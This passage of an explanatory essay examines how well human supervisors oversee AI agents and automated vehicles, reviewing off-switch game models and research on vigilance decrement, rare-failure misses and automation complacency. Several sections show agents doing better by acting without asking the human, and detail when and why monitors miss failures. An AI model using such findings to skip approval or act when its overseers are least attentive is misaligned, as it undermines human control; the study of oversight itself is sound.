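where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the harm equals β, the human lets it happen 27% of the time. If the harm is three times β, this falls to about 5%, and at ten times β it is about 1 in 22,000. The model therefore assumes that people almost never let serious harm pass. That may suit someone who sees the options clearly and weighs them carelessly. It doesn't suit the supervisor who took a child for a shadow, because the danger to the child did nothing to make the child easier to see.

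Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of human error. Let G be the average benefit of a good action and L the average harm of a bad one. Their result, rewritten in this notation, makes waiting better than acting at once when

p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fG.

The left side is the harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the good work that the human stops by mistake.

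Neth shows that a small error rate can make asking worse than not asking. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her real preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better not to ask. Nearly all of the loss comes from her turning down good bookings. Her acceptance is still strong evidence, since with both error rates at 1.2% it multiplies the odds that the booking is good by about 82. So a robot can have reason not to defer to a human whose approval is very informative.

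Neth also distinguishes deferring to a signal from learning from it. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still make the decision, asking would never leave Rob worse off on average. An engineer who trains on a log can likewise weigh each non-intervention as evidence instead of taking it as proof that the behavior was acceptable.

### When the human sees less than the machine

A perfectly rational human can also approve bad actions, if they lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, but not which version the code was written for. The assistant knows only about the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

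| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Half of the runs the user allows still go wrong, even though the user reasons correctly. The user allows one of the two harmful combinations and blocks one of the two useful ones, so m and f are both 50% and the odds factor is 1, which means that the user's consent is no evidence about whether a run will succeed. Asking is still better than always running the code, because it avoids the −5. The assistant would do better still by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75.

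Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the human has all the relevant information that the machine observes. The original off-switch game meets this condition because the human knows U. The condition usually fails when an agent has sensors that its supervisor can't read or has inspected files that the supervisor hasn't opened.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a warehouse example. A robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, but the operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The retrieval is worth +430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not, so at her estimate its expected value is +49 and she would let it go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%.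 Her decision is the same whether the bracket is sound or broken, so it contains no information about the bracket.

If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the retrieval. If she doesn't treat the question as a warning, asking achieves nothing, and in Tong's model the robot goes ahead without asking. The stack topples or the item falls in 90% of hazardous retrievals and never in safe ones, so she will probably still find out about the hazard after the first accident.

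## Does a supervisor's attention hold up over time?

The calculations so far use a fixed miss rate for each supervisor. Real supervisors may watch for hours, and if their attention fades, the absence of an intervention late in the shift is weaker evidence than its absence in the first few minutes. Psychologists call a drop in detections or a slowing of responses as monitoring continues the vigilance decrement.

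Research on whether attention holds up over time began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth started investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory test he designed to imitate the radar. Observers watched a line like a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

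Mackworth published the results in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

In later tasks, the decline came much sooner. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and report any that stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. Detections fall within three minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the smooth decline of the group, so an operator can't apply an average curve to a particular supervisor.

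### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Suppose the delivery vehicle's supervisor catches 30 of the 50 problems in 1,000 windows at the start of a shift, but only 20 of 50 later, while the vehicle drives as before. In terms of signal detection theory, the supervisor may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter response criterion. The supervisor may also have stopped watching for part of the time, in what researchers call lapses.

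The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example. The stricter criterion leaves d′ at 2.3, and the lapses take up a third of the time.

| | Caught | Missed | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 20 | 30 | 19 or more |
| Later, with lapses | 20 | 30 | 13 |

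All three explanations leave the same 30 blank entries in the log, so an engineer who trains on the untouched windows gets the same number of mislabeled ones. But what the operator should do depends on the cause. A supervisor who has become too strict about when to intervene could catch more problems by acting on weaker suspicion. If the supervisor can no longer tell a drift from a normal turn, that change would mostly add unnecessary interventions. It wouldn't help a supervisor who is daydreaming, because they have no suspicion to act on.

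A stricter criterion also reduces the number of interventions, from 49 to 25 in the example, so an operator who compares early and late hours might wrongly conclude that the vehicle drives better in the afternoon.

Researchers have disagreed about why observers miss more signals over time since 1963, when two studies reached opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in observers watching for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand. Reviews in the 1970s mostly favored the criterion explanation. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity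 in a much wider range of tasks.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses of sensitivity were an artifact. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false alarms, but observers in most vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms to begin with. Once false alarms reach zero they can't fall further, so the drop in detections looks like a loss of sensitivity.

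For example, an observer might see 300 normal events in each half of a session. In the first half, the observer reports 90% of signals and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each normal event. In the second half, the observer applies a stricter criterion, and these figures fall to 70% and about one in 17,000. The true d′ is about 4.4 in both halves. But each half will probably contain no false alarms, and d′ has no finite value when the false alarm rate is zero. If a researcher follows a common correction and replaces each zero with 0.5 false alarms, the measured d′ falls from 4.2 in the first half to 3.5 in the second.

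Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a series of words and report the names of four-legged creatures. One group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these other creature names, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall.

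In a newer approach, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity flattens it. Lapses make people miss even obvious signals, so the curve levels off below 100%.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes. A commentary on that paper, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found support for only two causes, changes in the response criterion and in the lapse rate. A preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar result. *Deconstructing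 the Vigilance Decrement*, which analyzes judgments about the distance between pairs of small visual probes, also reports changes in the criterion and in lapses but not in sensitivity.

In their 2025 review, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the criterion and lapses as the robust predictors in recent studies. Klein and Feltmate, reviewing the evidence the same year, agree that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact, but consider it unwarranted to reject such losses across all vigilance tasks. The evidence for a stricter criterion and for lapses is therefore fairly strong, while the contribution of sensitivity probably depends on the task.

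Some of the shift in criterion may come from learning rather than fatigue. Klein and Feltmate discuss the idea that observers start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. A supervisor fresh from training with frequent staged failures might make the same adjustment in the first hour of real work.

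### Simulated automated driving

Several experiments have looked for the decrement in drivers who supervise a partly automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), 22 young adults supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes. The car steered and kept its speed by itself but could not recognize other cars that had stopped dangerously at intersections. The participants had to tell these from cars that had stopped safely and press a button on the steering wheel when they saw a dangerous one.

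Drivers monitoring automated vehicles detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also tended to react more slowly, and they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

A decline of this size would make non-intervention weaker evidence for the delivery vehicle. If its supervisor catches 70% of problems at first and 30% fewer later, the catch rate falls to 49% and m rises from 30% to 51%. With f at 2%, a non-intervention multiplies the odds of acceptable behavior by 3.3 at the start but only 1.9 at the end.

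The same researchers followed up in 2019 with 60 licensed drivers in four groups. Half of the drivers saw a stopped car every two seconds, and the other half saw one every four seconds. At each pace, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road for half of the drivers and appeared on a random side for the rest. Each car was visible for about a third of a second, and roughly one in 19 was a hazard.

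Rice University, where DeLucia worked, reported that accuracy dropped "between 7 and 21 percent" over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of the hazards. The university did not specify whether the drops were in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, but the difference is modest. From 88%, the largest drop would leave 67% in the first case and about 70% in the second.

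Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came faster and when they couldn't predict the side. The researchers took this as a sign that monitoring overloads people, although the decline over time was not clearly steeper in the harder conditions.

Others blame underload, in which a monotonous task lets the mind wander. Mishler and Chen tested the two ideas against each other in *Boring but Demanding*. They showed 117 participants a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive with 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 of which crossed the center line. Participants had to press the space bar each time a car crossed. One group also answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another answered eight questions about the road, such as the current speed limit,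 and a third had no questions.

| Quarter of the hazards | Detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1.03 s |
| Second | 96.6% | 1.05 s |
| Third | 93.4% | 1.12 s |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 1.11 s |

The hazards were easy to spot, and the detection rate fell by only about five percentage points, but the miss rate rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. If these figures applied to a supervisor, a non-intervention would multiply the odds that the behavior was acceptable by about 16 instead of about 74. An operator who looks only at the detection rate could easily overlook this change.

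Participants who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of hazards over the whole drive, compared with 94.5% in each of the other two groups. Mishler and Chen concluded that both explanations were partly right, because the questions helped people stay engaged but questions about the road also competed with the hazards for visual attention.

Their participants adopted a stricter criterion over time, and their measured sensitivity fell, as it did in the 2019 study. The loss of sensitivity is less certain, because both studies measured it with A′. Klein and Feltmate report simulations in which A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same.

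*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarizes a later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues that gives better evidence of a real loss. Participants' performance held steady over time when they drove the simulated car themselves. When the car was partly automated, they raised more false alarms as time went on and became worse at telling hazards from safe cars. A stricter criterion would have reduced false alarms, so it can't fully explain the decline.

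Eddine and colleagues also describe an experiment by Biondi and colleagues in which detection performance declined faster under partial automation than in manual driving. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of time or driving mode on response times to hazards, though response times rose slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

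These tasks are easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants only have to press a button or the space bar when they notice a problem. A driver would also have to take the wheel, work out what to do and steer around the hazard. The experiments therefore measure how often people notice problems, and some of the problems they notice would still lead to accidents on a road.

The hazards were also far more frequent than real failures usually are, with Mishler and Chen's participants seeing one about every 40 seconds. The invented delivery vehicle is meant to be fairly unreliable, yet it misbehaves only once every 200 seconds on average. People may miss a larger share of problems when problems are rarer, so the simulators could overstate how well supervisors perform. But few real drivers have to judge a new car every two seconds for 40 minutes, and that pace may tire people.

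Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier research on vigilance in driving and found little overlap between the tasks used in driving studies and the classic laboratory tasks. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road studies. The percentages from the simulators are therefore a poor guide to how much vigilance declines on real roads, even if it declines there too.

### Professionals at work

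The evidence from people doing their actual jobs is much thinner and less consistent. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four earlier studies in real workplaces:

- A brief Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that detections dropped after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. It gave few details of its methods.
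- A study of 16 radar operators mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline.
- A study at an international airport compared baggage screeners who worked for their usual 20 minutes with others who worked for up to an hour and could choose when to take a break. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. A decline did develop when the workload was high.
- A Norwegian study covered 148 radiologists and the breast X-rays, or mammograms, of 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases after a break, the rate at which radiologists detected cancer fell by about 5%, and the rate at which they recalled healthy women for further tests fell by 19%. The study did not include cancers that the radiologists had missed.

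Taylor-Phillips and colleagues added a fifth study, with data on more than a million women and 360 experts from 46 English screening centers. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her. The computer system recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases an expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They could also estimate how many cancers the experts missed, because they knew which women had a cancer that screening found and which developed symptoms of one within three years.

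The data came from a trial in which, for half of the women, the second expert read the cases in reverse order. Cases near the end of one expert's session were therefore near the beginning of the other's, so the researchers could check whether the late cases were simply easier or harder than the early ones.

The researchers found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected over as many as 200 consecutive cases, or about two hours at the median pace. The average time per case dropped from 74 to 55 seconds. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because the experts recalled fewer women who did not have cancer. In the terms used for supervisors, f fell while m stayed about the same, so a decision not to recall a woman was about as reassuring at the end of a session as at the start.

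The study is large, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decline in cancer detection. For every five additional cases since a break, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, that interval runs from roughly 21% lower odds to 3% higher. The evidence that unnecessary recalls fell is much stronger than the evidence that detection stayed stable.

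Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became stricter during a session, as observers do in the laboratory. This reduced detections only slightly because the experts began with a very lax criterion. They recalled nearly 5% of women at first, although only about 1% had cancer, so the doubtful cases they later passed over were mostly healthy. In Norway, where the cancer detection rate did fall slightly, the experts may have started from a stricter position. A supervisor who intervenes on slight suspicion therefore has more room to raise that threshold before the miss rate rises much than one who already waits for clear evidence.

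The experts also worked under better conditions than most laboratory observers. A tumor stays on the screen for as long as the expert wants to look, whereas a double jump of Mackworth's clock hand is over in a moment. The experts could also choose when to rest. They had years of practice, and they knew that a missed cancer could kill the patient, while participants in an experiment know that missing a signal would do no serious harm.

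The psychologist Peter Hancock argues more broadly that the decrement arises largely because laboratories impose a tedious watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that many jobs still require monitoring, and that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines under more realistic conditions.

The remote supervisor of a delivery vehicle has some of the experts' advantages, such as knowing that a mistake could injure someone. But the supervisor has to keep up with the vehicle, and a child between two parked cars may be visible for only a second or two. A programmer who reviews a software agent's proposed change before it runs is more like the mammogram readers, because the code stays on the screen until the programmer decides.

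## Are failures missed more often when they become rare?

If engineers fix most of the delivery vehicle's faults, its supervisor will see fewer problems in a shift, but may miss a larger share of them. In many experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect depends on how often targets appear, unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long somebody has been watching.

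Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Ignoring false alarms, an answer of "no tool" multiplied the odds that the picture contained none by about 14 when tools were most common and by only 3.3 when they were rarest.

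### Stricter judgments and shorter searches

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) report in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that people demand more evidence and give up sooner when targets are rare. The first change is in their response criterion, and the second is in their quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before deciding that there is nothing to find. Their sensitivity, d′, did not vary with prevalence.

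A stricter criterion is often reasonable when problems are rare. Suppose a faint shape on the screen is ten times as likely to appear when there is a problem as when there is none. If half of all windows contain a problem, there is about a 91% chance of a problem when the shape appears. If one window in a hundred does, the chance is only about 9%, and an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should ignore the shape. But this reasoning treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a miss could injure a child and an unnecessary intervention only delays a grocery delivery, a 9% chance of a problem is more than enough reason to stop the vehicle.

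*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, is the best summary of the evidence on the criterion. Each comparison was between a condition with a target on about half of the trials and one with rarer targets. When targets were rare, observers had a much stricter criterion, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, so the true shift may be smaller.

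*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) gives evidence on the quitting threshold. In the study, 141 students looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Their score (the percentage of targets found minus the percentage of false alarms) fell from 56 when half of the displays had a T to 40 when one in ten did. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to score higher when targets were rare (a correlation of 0.79). In an earlier study of 40 people that Peltier and Becker cite, 3 found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them.

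How much the two settings matter depends on the job. A programmer who reviews a software agent's changes may stop reading sooner after a hundred changes without a fault. The delivery vehicle's supervisor can shorten the search only by spending less time on each camera view, so a stricter criterion is probably the greater danger there.

The low-prevalence effect occurs when people monitor a changing scene. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) modeled their task on lifeguarding. Participants watched 8 to 20 gray disks fade in and out, and had to report any disk that stayed faint for too long. Those who watched for rarer events missed a larger share of them. Some participants also had to report occasional red circles, which Paavola and Moore hoped would help. This extra task narrowed the gap between the rare-event and common-event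 groups, but only because people missed more of the common events.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether professionals also show the effect, in a study that Wolfe (2016) reviews in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so an experiment at that rate would take thousands of cases. The researchers instead added 100 test cases to a hospital's normal workload, with the radiologists' consent. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that half of the test cases had cancer and that the researchers spread all 100 over nine months, so cancer stayed almost as rare as usual.

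Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic. The comparison is strong because the images were identical, but the settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the session knew they were in a test, and the clinic has interruptions and time pressure that a test may lack.

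Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who check cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. A much larger set of baggage data comes from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. Thirty of these kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players weren't professionals, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize for other reasons.

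Still, the game suggests that people respond to how often each kind of target appears, not only to how often they see any target. A supervisor who steps in several times an hour because the vehicle brakes too late might seem well practiced at catching failures, but still miss the one time it drives the wrong way down a street.

### Dashcam videos

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports the experiments closest to supervising a vehicle. Licensed drivers watched real dashboard camera recordings, with hazards such as animals, pedestrians and cars that braked suddenly. Each clip lasted a third of a second and ended just before the driver in the recording visibly reacted. Participants then pressed a key to report whether they had seen something that would require them to respond.

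In the first experiment, 16 people each completed two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and 20 of 500 in the other, where the researchers told participants that hazards would be relatively rare. After every clip, the screen showed whether the answer was correct. Participants missed 18.2% of hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare, while the false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their ability to distinguish clips with hazards from clips without them did not change significantly, so the main cause was a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard.

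We can treat a "no hazard" answer as the equivalent of a non-intervention. This answer multiplied the odds that a scene was safe by 5.0 when hazards were common, but only by 2.5 when they were rare. Even so, about 17% of "no hazard" answers were wrong when hazards were common and only about 1.7% when they were rare, because nearly all of the scenes were then safe.

Four further experiments changed the feedback, the prevalence or the way participants answered.

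| Experiment | Prevalences | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| The same, with a chance to correct the answer | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback after every clip, rarer hazards | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

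People were allowed to correct their answers, to test whether they had pressed "no hazard" out of habit. They still missed hazards nearly twice as often when hazards were rare as when they were common, so habitual presses explain little of the effect. When people got no feedback on individual clips, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

In the last experiment, the researchers warned half of the 32 participants that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it", but the warning made no significant difference. The figure of 56.9% is imprecise because each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a single miss changed that person's rate by 20 percentage points.

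A supervisor might miss minor problems more often as they become rare but still notice anything dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested this possibility with the same data. Another 48 drivers had rated every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), and Song and Wolfe divided the hazards into four groups by median rating.

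People missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards overall. In the first experiment, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous group and by 12 points for the most dangerous group. But because people missed few of the most dangerous hazards when hazards were common, the 12-point increase at least doubled the miss rate for that group.

The evidence for the most dangerous group is weaker in the other experiments. When participants could correct their answers, the difference was only 6 points and no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Some misses of obvious dangers in the first experiment may therefore have been slips. Such slips could still matter on a road, where a driver may not have time to correct them.

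Song and Wolfe also measured how dangerous a scene had to look before people called it a hazard half the time. With feedback after every clip, this point was 0.30 higher on the rating scale when hazards were rare. Without feedback, it was 0.13 higher. This difference was significant, so in their analysis feedback strengthened the low-prevalence effect but was not necessary for it.

These experiments differ from supervision, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a real street. Even at 1% prevalence, participants were shown about ten hazards an hour, while an ordinary driver may go for hours without a near-collision. But drivers can often see a danger develop over several seconds, and they have much more to lose by missing it.

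### When a rare category widens

People can also react to rarity in the opposite way, by counting more ambiguous cases as the rare thing. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which Levari and colleagues showed people single dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. In the standard version, half of the dots come from the blue end at first, and that share then declines. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Other participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rare, and more of the ambiguous research proposals to be unethical as unethical ones became rare.

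A supervisor who reacted this way would become stricter as the vehicle improved. Once the vehicle stopped mounting the curb, the supervisor might take over whenever it braked a little sharply. The miss rate m would fall, the unnecessary intervention rate f would rise, and a non-intervention would probably be better evidence of acceptable behavior than before.

In 2021, Lyu and other colleagues repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer. Without feedback, people widened the category of blue, as in the original study, but with feedback they narrowed it, as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

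Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can learn about their own errors. When targets are rare, most trials have no target, so most errors that feedback reveals are false alarms. People correct for these by reporting fewer targets. Without feedback, they know only how often they have answered "no". A long run of "no" answers could mean that targets are rare or that they have been too strict, and some people react to the second possibility by reporting more targets.

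Feedback also matters in more realistic tasks, but the widening is often weak or absent. Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during each part of the experiment. Both groups adopted a stricter criterion when they received feedback, although the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed reliably without it. The dashcam experiments showed no widening either.

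Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found signs that people widen what they count as a target when targets are less common. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 who received feedback missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at the lower prevalence.

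How clearly a category is defined may also matter. Lyu and colleagues note that widening is strongest where no clear standard exists, as with "blue". If that carries over to supervision, rarity could shift a supervisor's standard for "too close to the cyclist" more than their standard for running a red light, which is a clear violation.

### Which pattern applies to supervisors

Supervisors rarely get the kind of feedback that produced the strongest low-prevalence effects. If they miss a problem and nothing bad happens, they usually don't find out. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for work where feedback is rare.

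Supervisors do get some feedback, however, and it may be one-sided. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that drivers often give themselves feedback, for example by realizing that they didn't need to brake. Because many of the errors they notice this way are false alarms, noticing them could make drivers less willing to react to a real hazard. A supervisor who takes over and finds only a shadow could likewise become less willing to intervene. But taking over often prevents anyone from seeing whether the vehicle would have corrected itself.

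Supervisors also usually know that failures are rare, and that knowledge alone may be enough to make them miss more. Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which people adopted a stricter criterion without any feedback because the researchers had told them the prevalence or because they knew it from their work, as the radiologists in Evans's study did. The dashcam experiments are a partial exception, since participants who got no feedback on individual clips knew that hazards would be relatively rare, yet their miss rate hardly rose.

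The effects of earlier experience can also persist. In the blood cell study, participants stayed strict after the part with feedback, even though half of the cells in the next part were abnormal again. *How one block of trials influences the next* also reports that people in a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions became stricter after a block of rare targets with feedback. A supervisor's habits may therefore depend partly on how often the agent failed while the supervisor was being trained, which is one reason some operators might want to plant test failures.

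In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students searched a simulated burning building for explosive cylinders among 25 that looked similar. Some trained with an average of six explosive cylinders per trial and were then tested with an average of two. Although they were correctly told to expect fewer, these students removed more harmless cylinders than people whose training had matched the test. Misses stayed low in all groups. By analogy, a supervisor who learned the job on an unreliable self-driving prototype might at first be too cautious with its improved successor. But the test lasted only six trials, so the experiment can't show whether that caution would last through months of good driving.

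It is therefore unclear whether supervisors miss a larger share of failures as failures become rare, or start counting more things as failures. None of these experiments followed people who supervised an agent while it improved. Among the professionals, the radiologists are probably the best guide because, like people who supervise agents, they seldom learn of a miss soon after making it. Their results give an operator good reason to plan for a rising miss rate, but not to assume a particular figure.

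### An agent that improves tenfold

To illustrate how a rising miss rate affects the log, suppose the delivery vehicle behaves unacceptably in 5% of ten-second windows and its supervisor misses 30% of these failures. After a year of training, failures fall to 0.5% of windows, but the miss rate rises to 60%. This doubling is close to the rise from 16% to 30% that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%. In the dashcam experiments, the same tenfold fall raised the miss rate from 36.6% to 56.9%.

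The table covers 10,000 windows, or about 28 hours of driving. It includes two other possibilities for the improved vehicle, one where the miss rate stays the same and one where it falls because the supervisor widens the category. It counts only interventions on real failures.

| | Failures | Interventions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vehicle, m = 30% | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Improved vehicle, m = 20% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
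| Improved vehicle, m = 30% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Improved vehicle, m = 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

If the miss rate rises to 60%, missed failures fall fivefold, from 150 to 30. Interventions fall 17.5-fold, from 350 to 20, although the vehicle fails only ten times less often. The supervisor goes from stepping in about every five minutes to about every 83 minutes.

The intervention rate overstates progress because it equals p(1 − m), and both factors have fallen. The prevalence p is a tenth of what it was, and the share of failures the supervisor catches, 1 − m, has fallen from 70% to 40%, so the intervention rate has fallen by a factor of 10 × 70/40, or 17.5. An operator who still believed that m was 30% would conclude from the 20 interventions that about 29 failures had occurred, when there were actually 50.

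Unnecessary interventions complicate the comparison. If f stays at 2%, the supervisor also intervenes on 190 acceptable windows at first and 199 later, so total interventions fall only from 540 to 219, which would hide most of the improvement. But a supervisor who misses more failures because of a stricter criterion also makes fewer unnecessary interventions. With d′ unchanged at about 2.6, f would fall from 2% to about 0.23%. Total interventions would then fall about 12.5-fold, from 540 to about 43, which still overstates the improvement.

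The improved vehicle is safer despite the higher miss rate. Even a supervisor who missed every failure would miss only 50, compared with 150 before. The number of misses falls whenever failures fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. A higher miss rate could cancel out a smaller improvement. If failures only halved, from 500 to 250, while the miss rate doubled from 30% to 60%, the supervisor would still miss 150.

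For an engineer who trains on the log, the untouched windows are also cleaner overall. If we ignore unnecessary interventions, about 1.6% of untouched windows contain a failure at first and about 0.3% do later. But the supervisor also marks a smaller share of the failures by intervening, 70% for the early vehicle and only 40% for the later one. A learning method that treats every untouched window as acceptable therefore mislabels 30 of the improved vehicle's failures as acceptable for every 20 it labels correctly.

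The miss rate can also rise even if the supervisor doesn't change. Suppose that half of the early vehicle's 500 failures are easy to see, and that the supervisor misses 10% of those and 50% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 30%, as before. Engineers who rely on interventions to find faults will probably fix more of the easy-to-see failures. If 5 of these and 45 hard-to-see ones remain, the same supervisor will miss about 23 of the 50, or 46%. An audit of the supervisor's work on the early vehicle would not reveal this increase, because the miss rate depends on which failures remain as well as on the supervisor.

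## Does trust in a capable agent make supervisors check less?

After the delivery vehicle has driven well for months, its supervisor may start answering customer messages during the shift and look up only when the vehicle reaches a busy junction. If the vehicle still fails often enough to need closer watching, the supervisor is showing automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well.

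The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect can also make a supervisor miss problems, even one who doesn't trust the system at all. Complacency comes from believing that the agent will handle problems, which leads the supervisor to look elsewhere, or to look without preparing to act. The three are hard to tell apart in practice because a capable agent runs for hours, fails rarely and earns trust.

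### Steady reliability and competing tasks

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. People in their experiment had to detect failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at this if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. Time at work can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both conditions. A plausible explanation is that the periods of poor reliability reminded people to keep checking.

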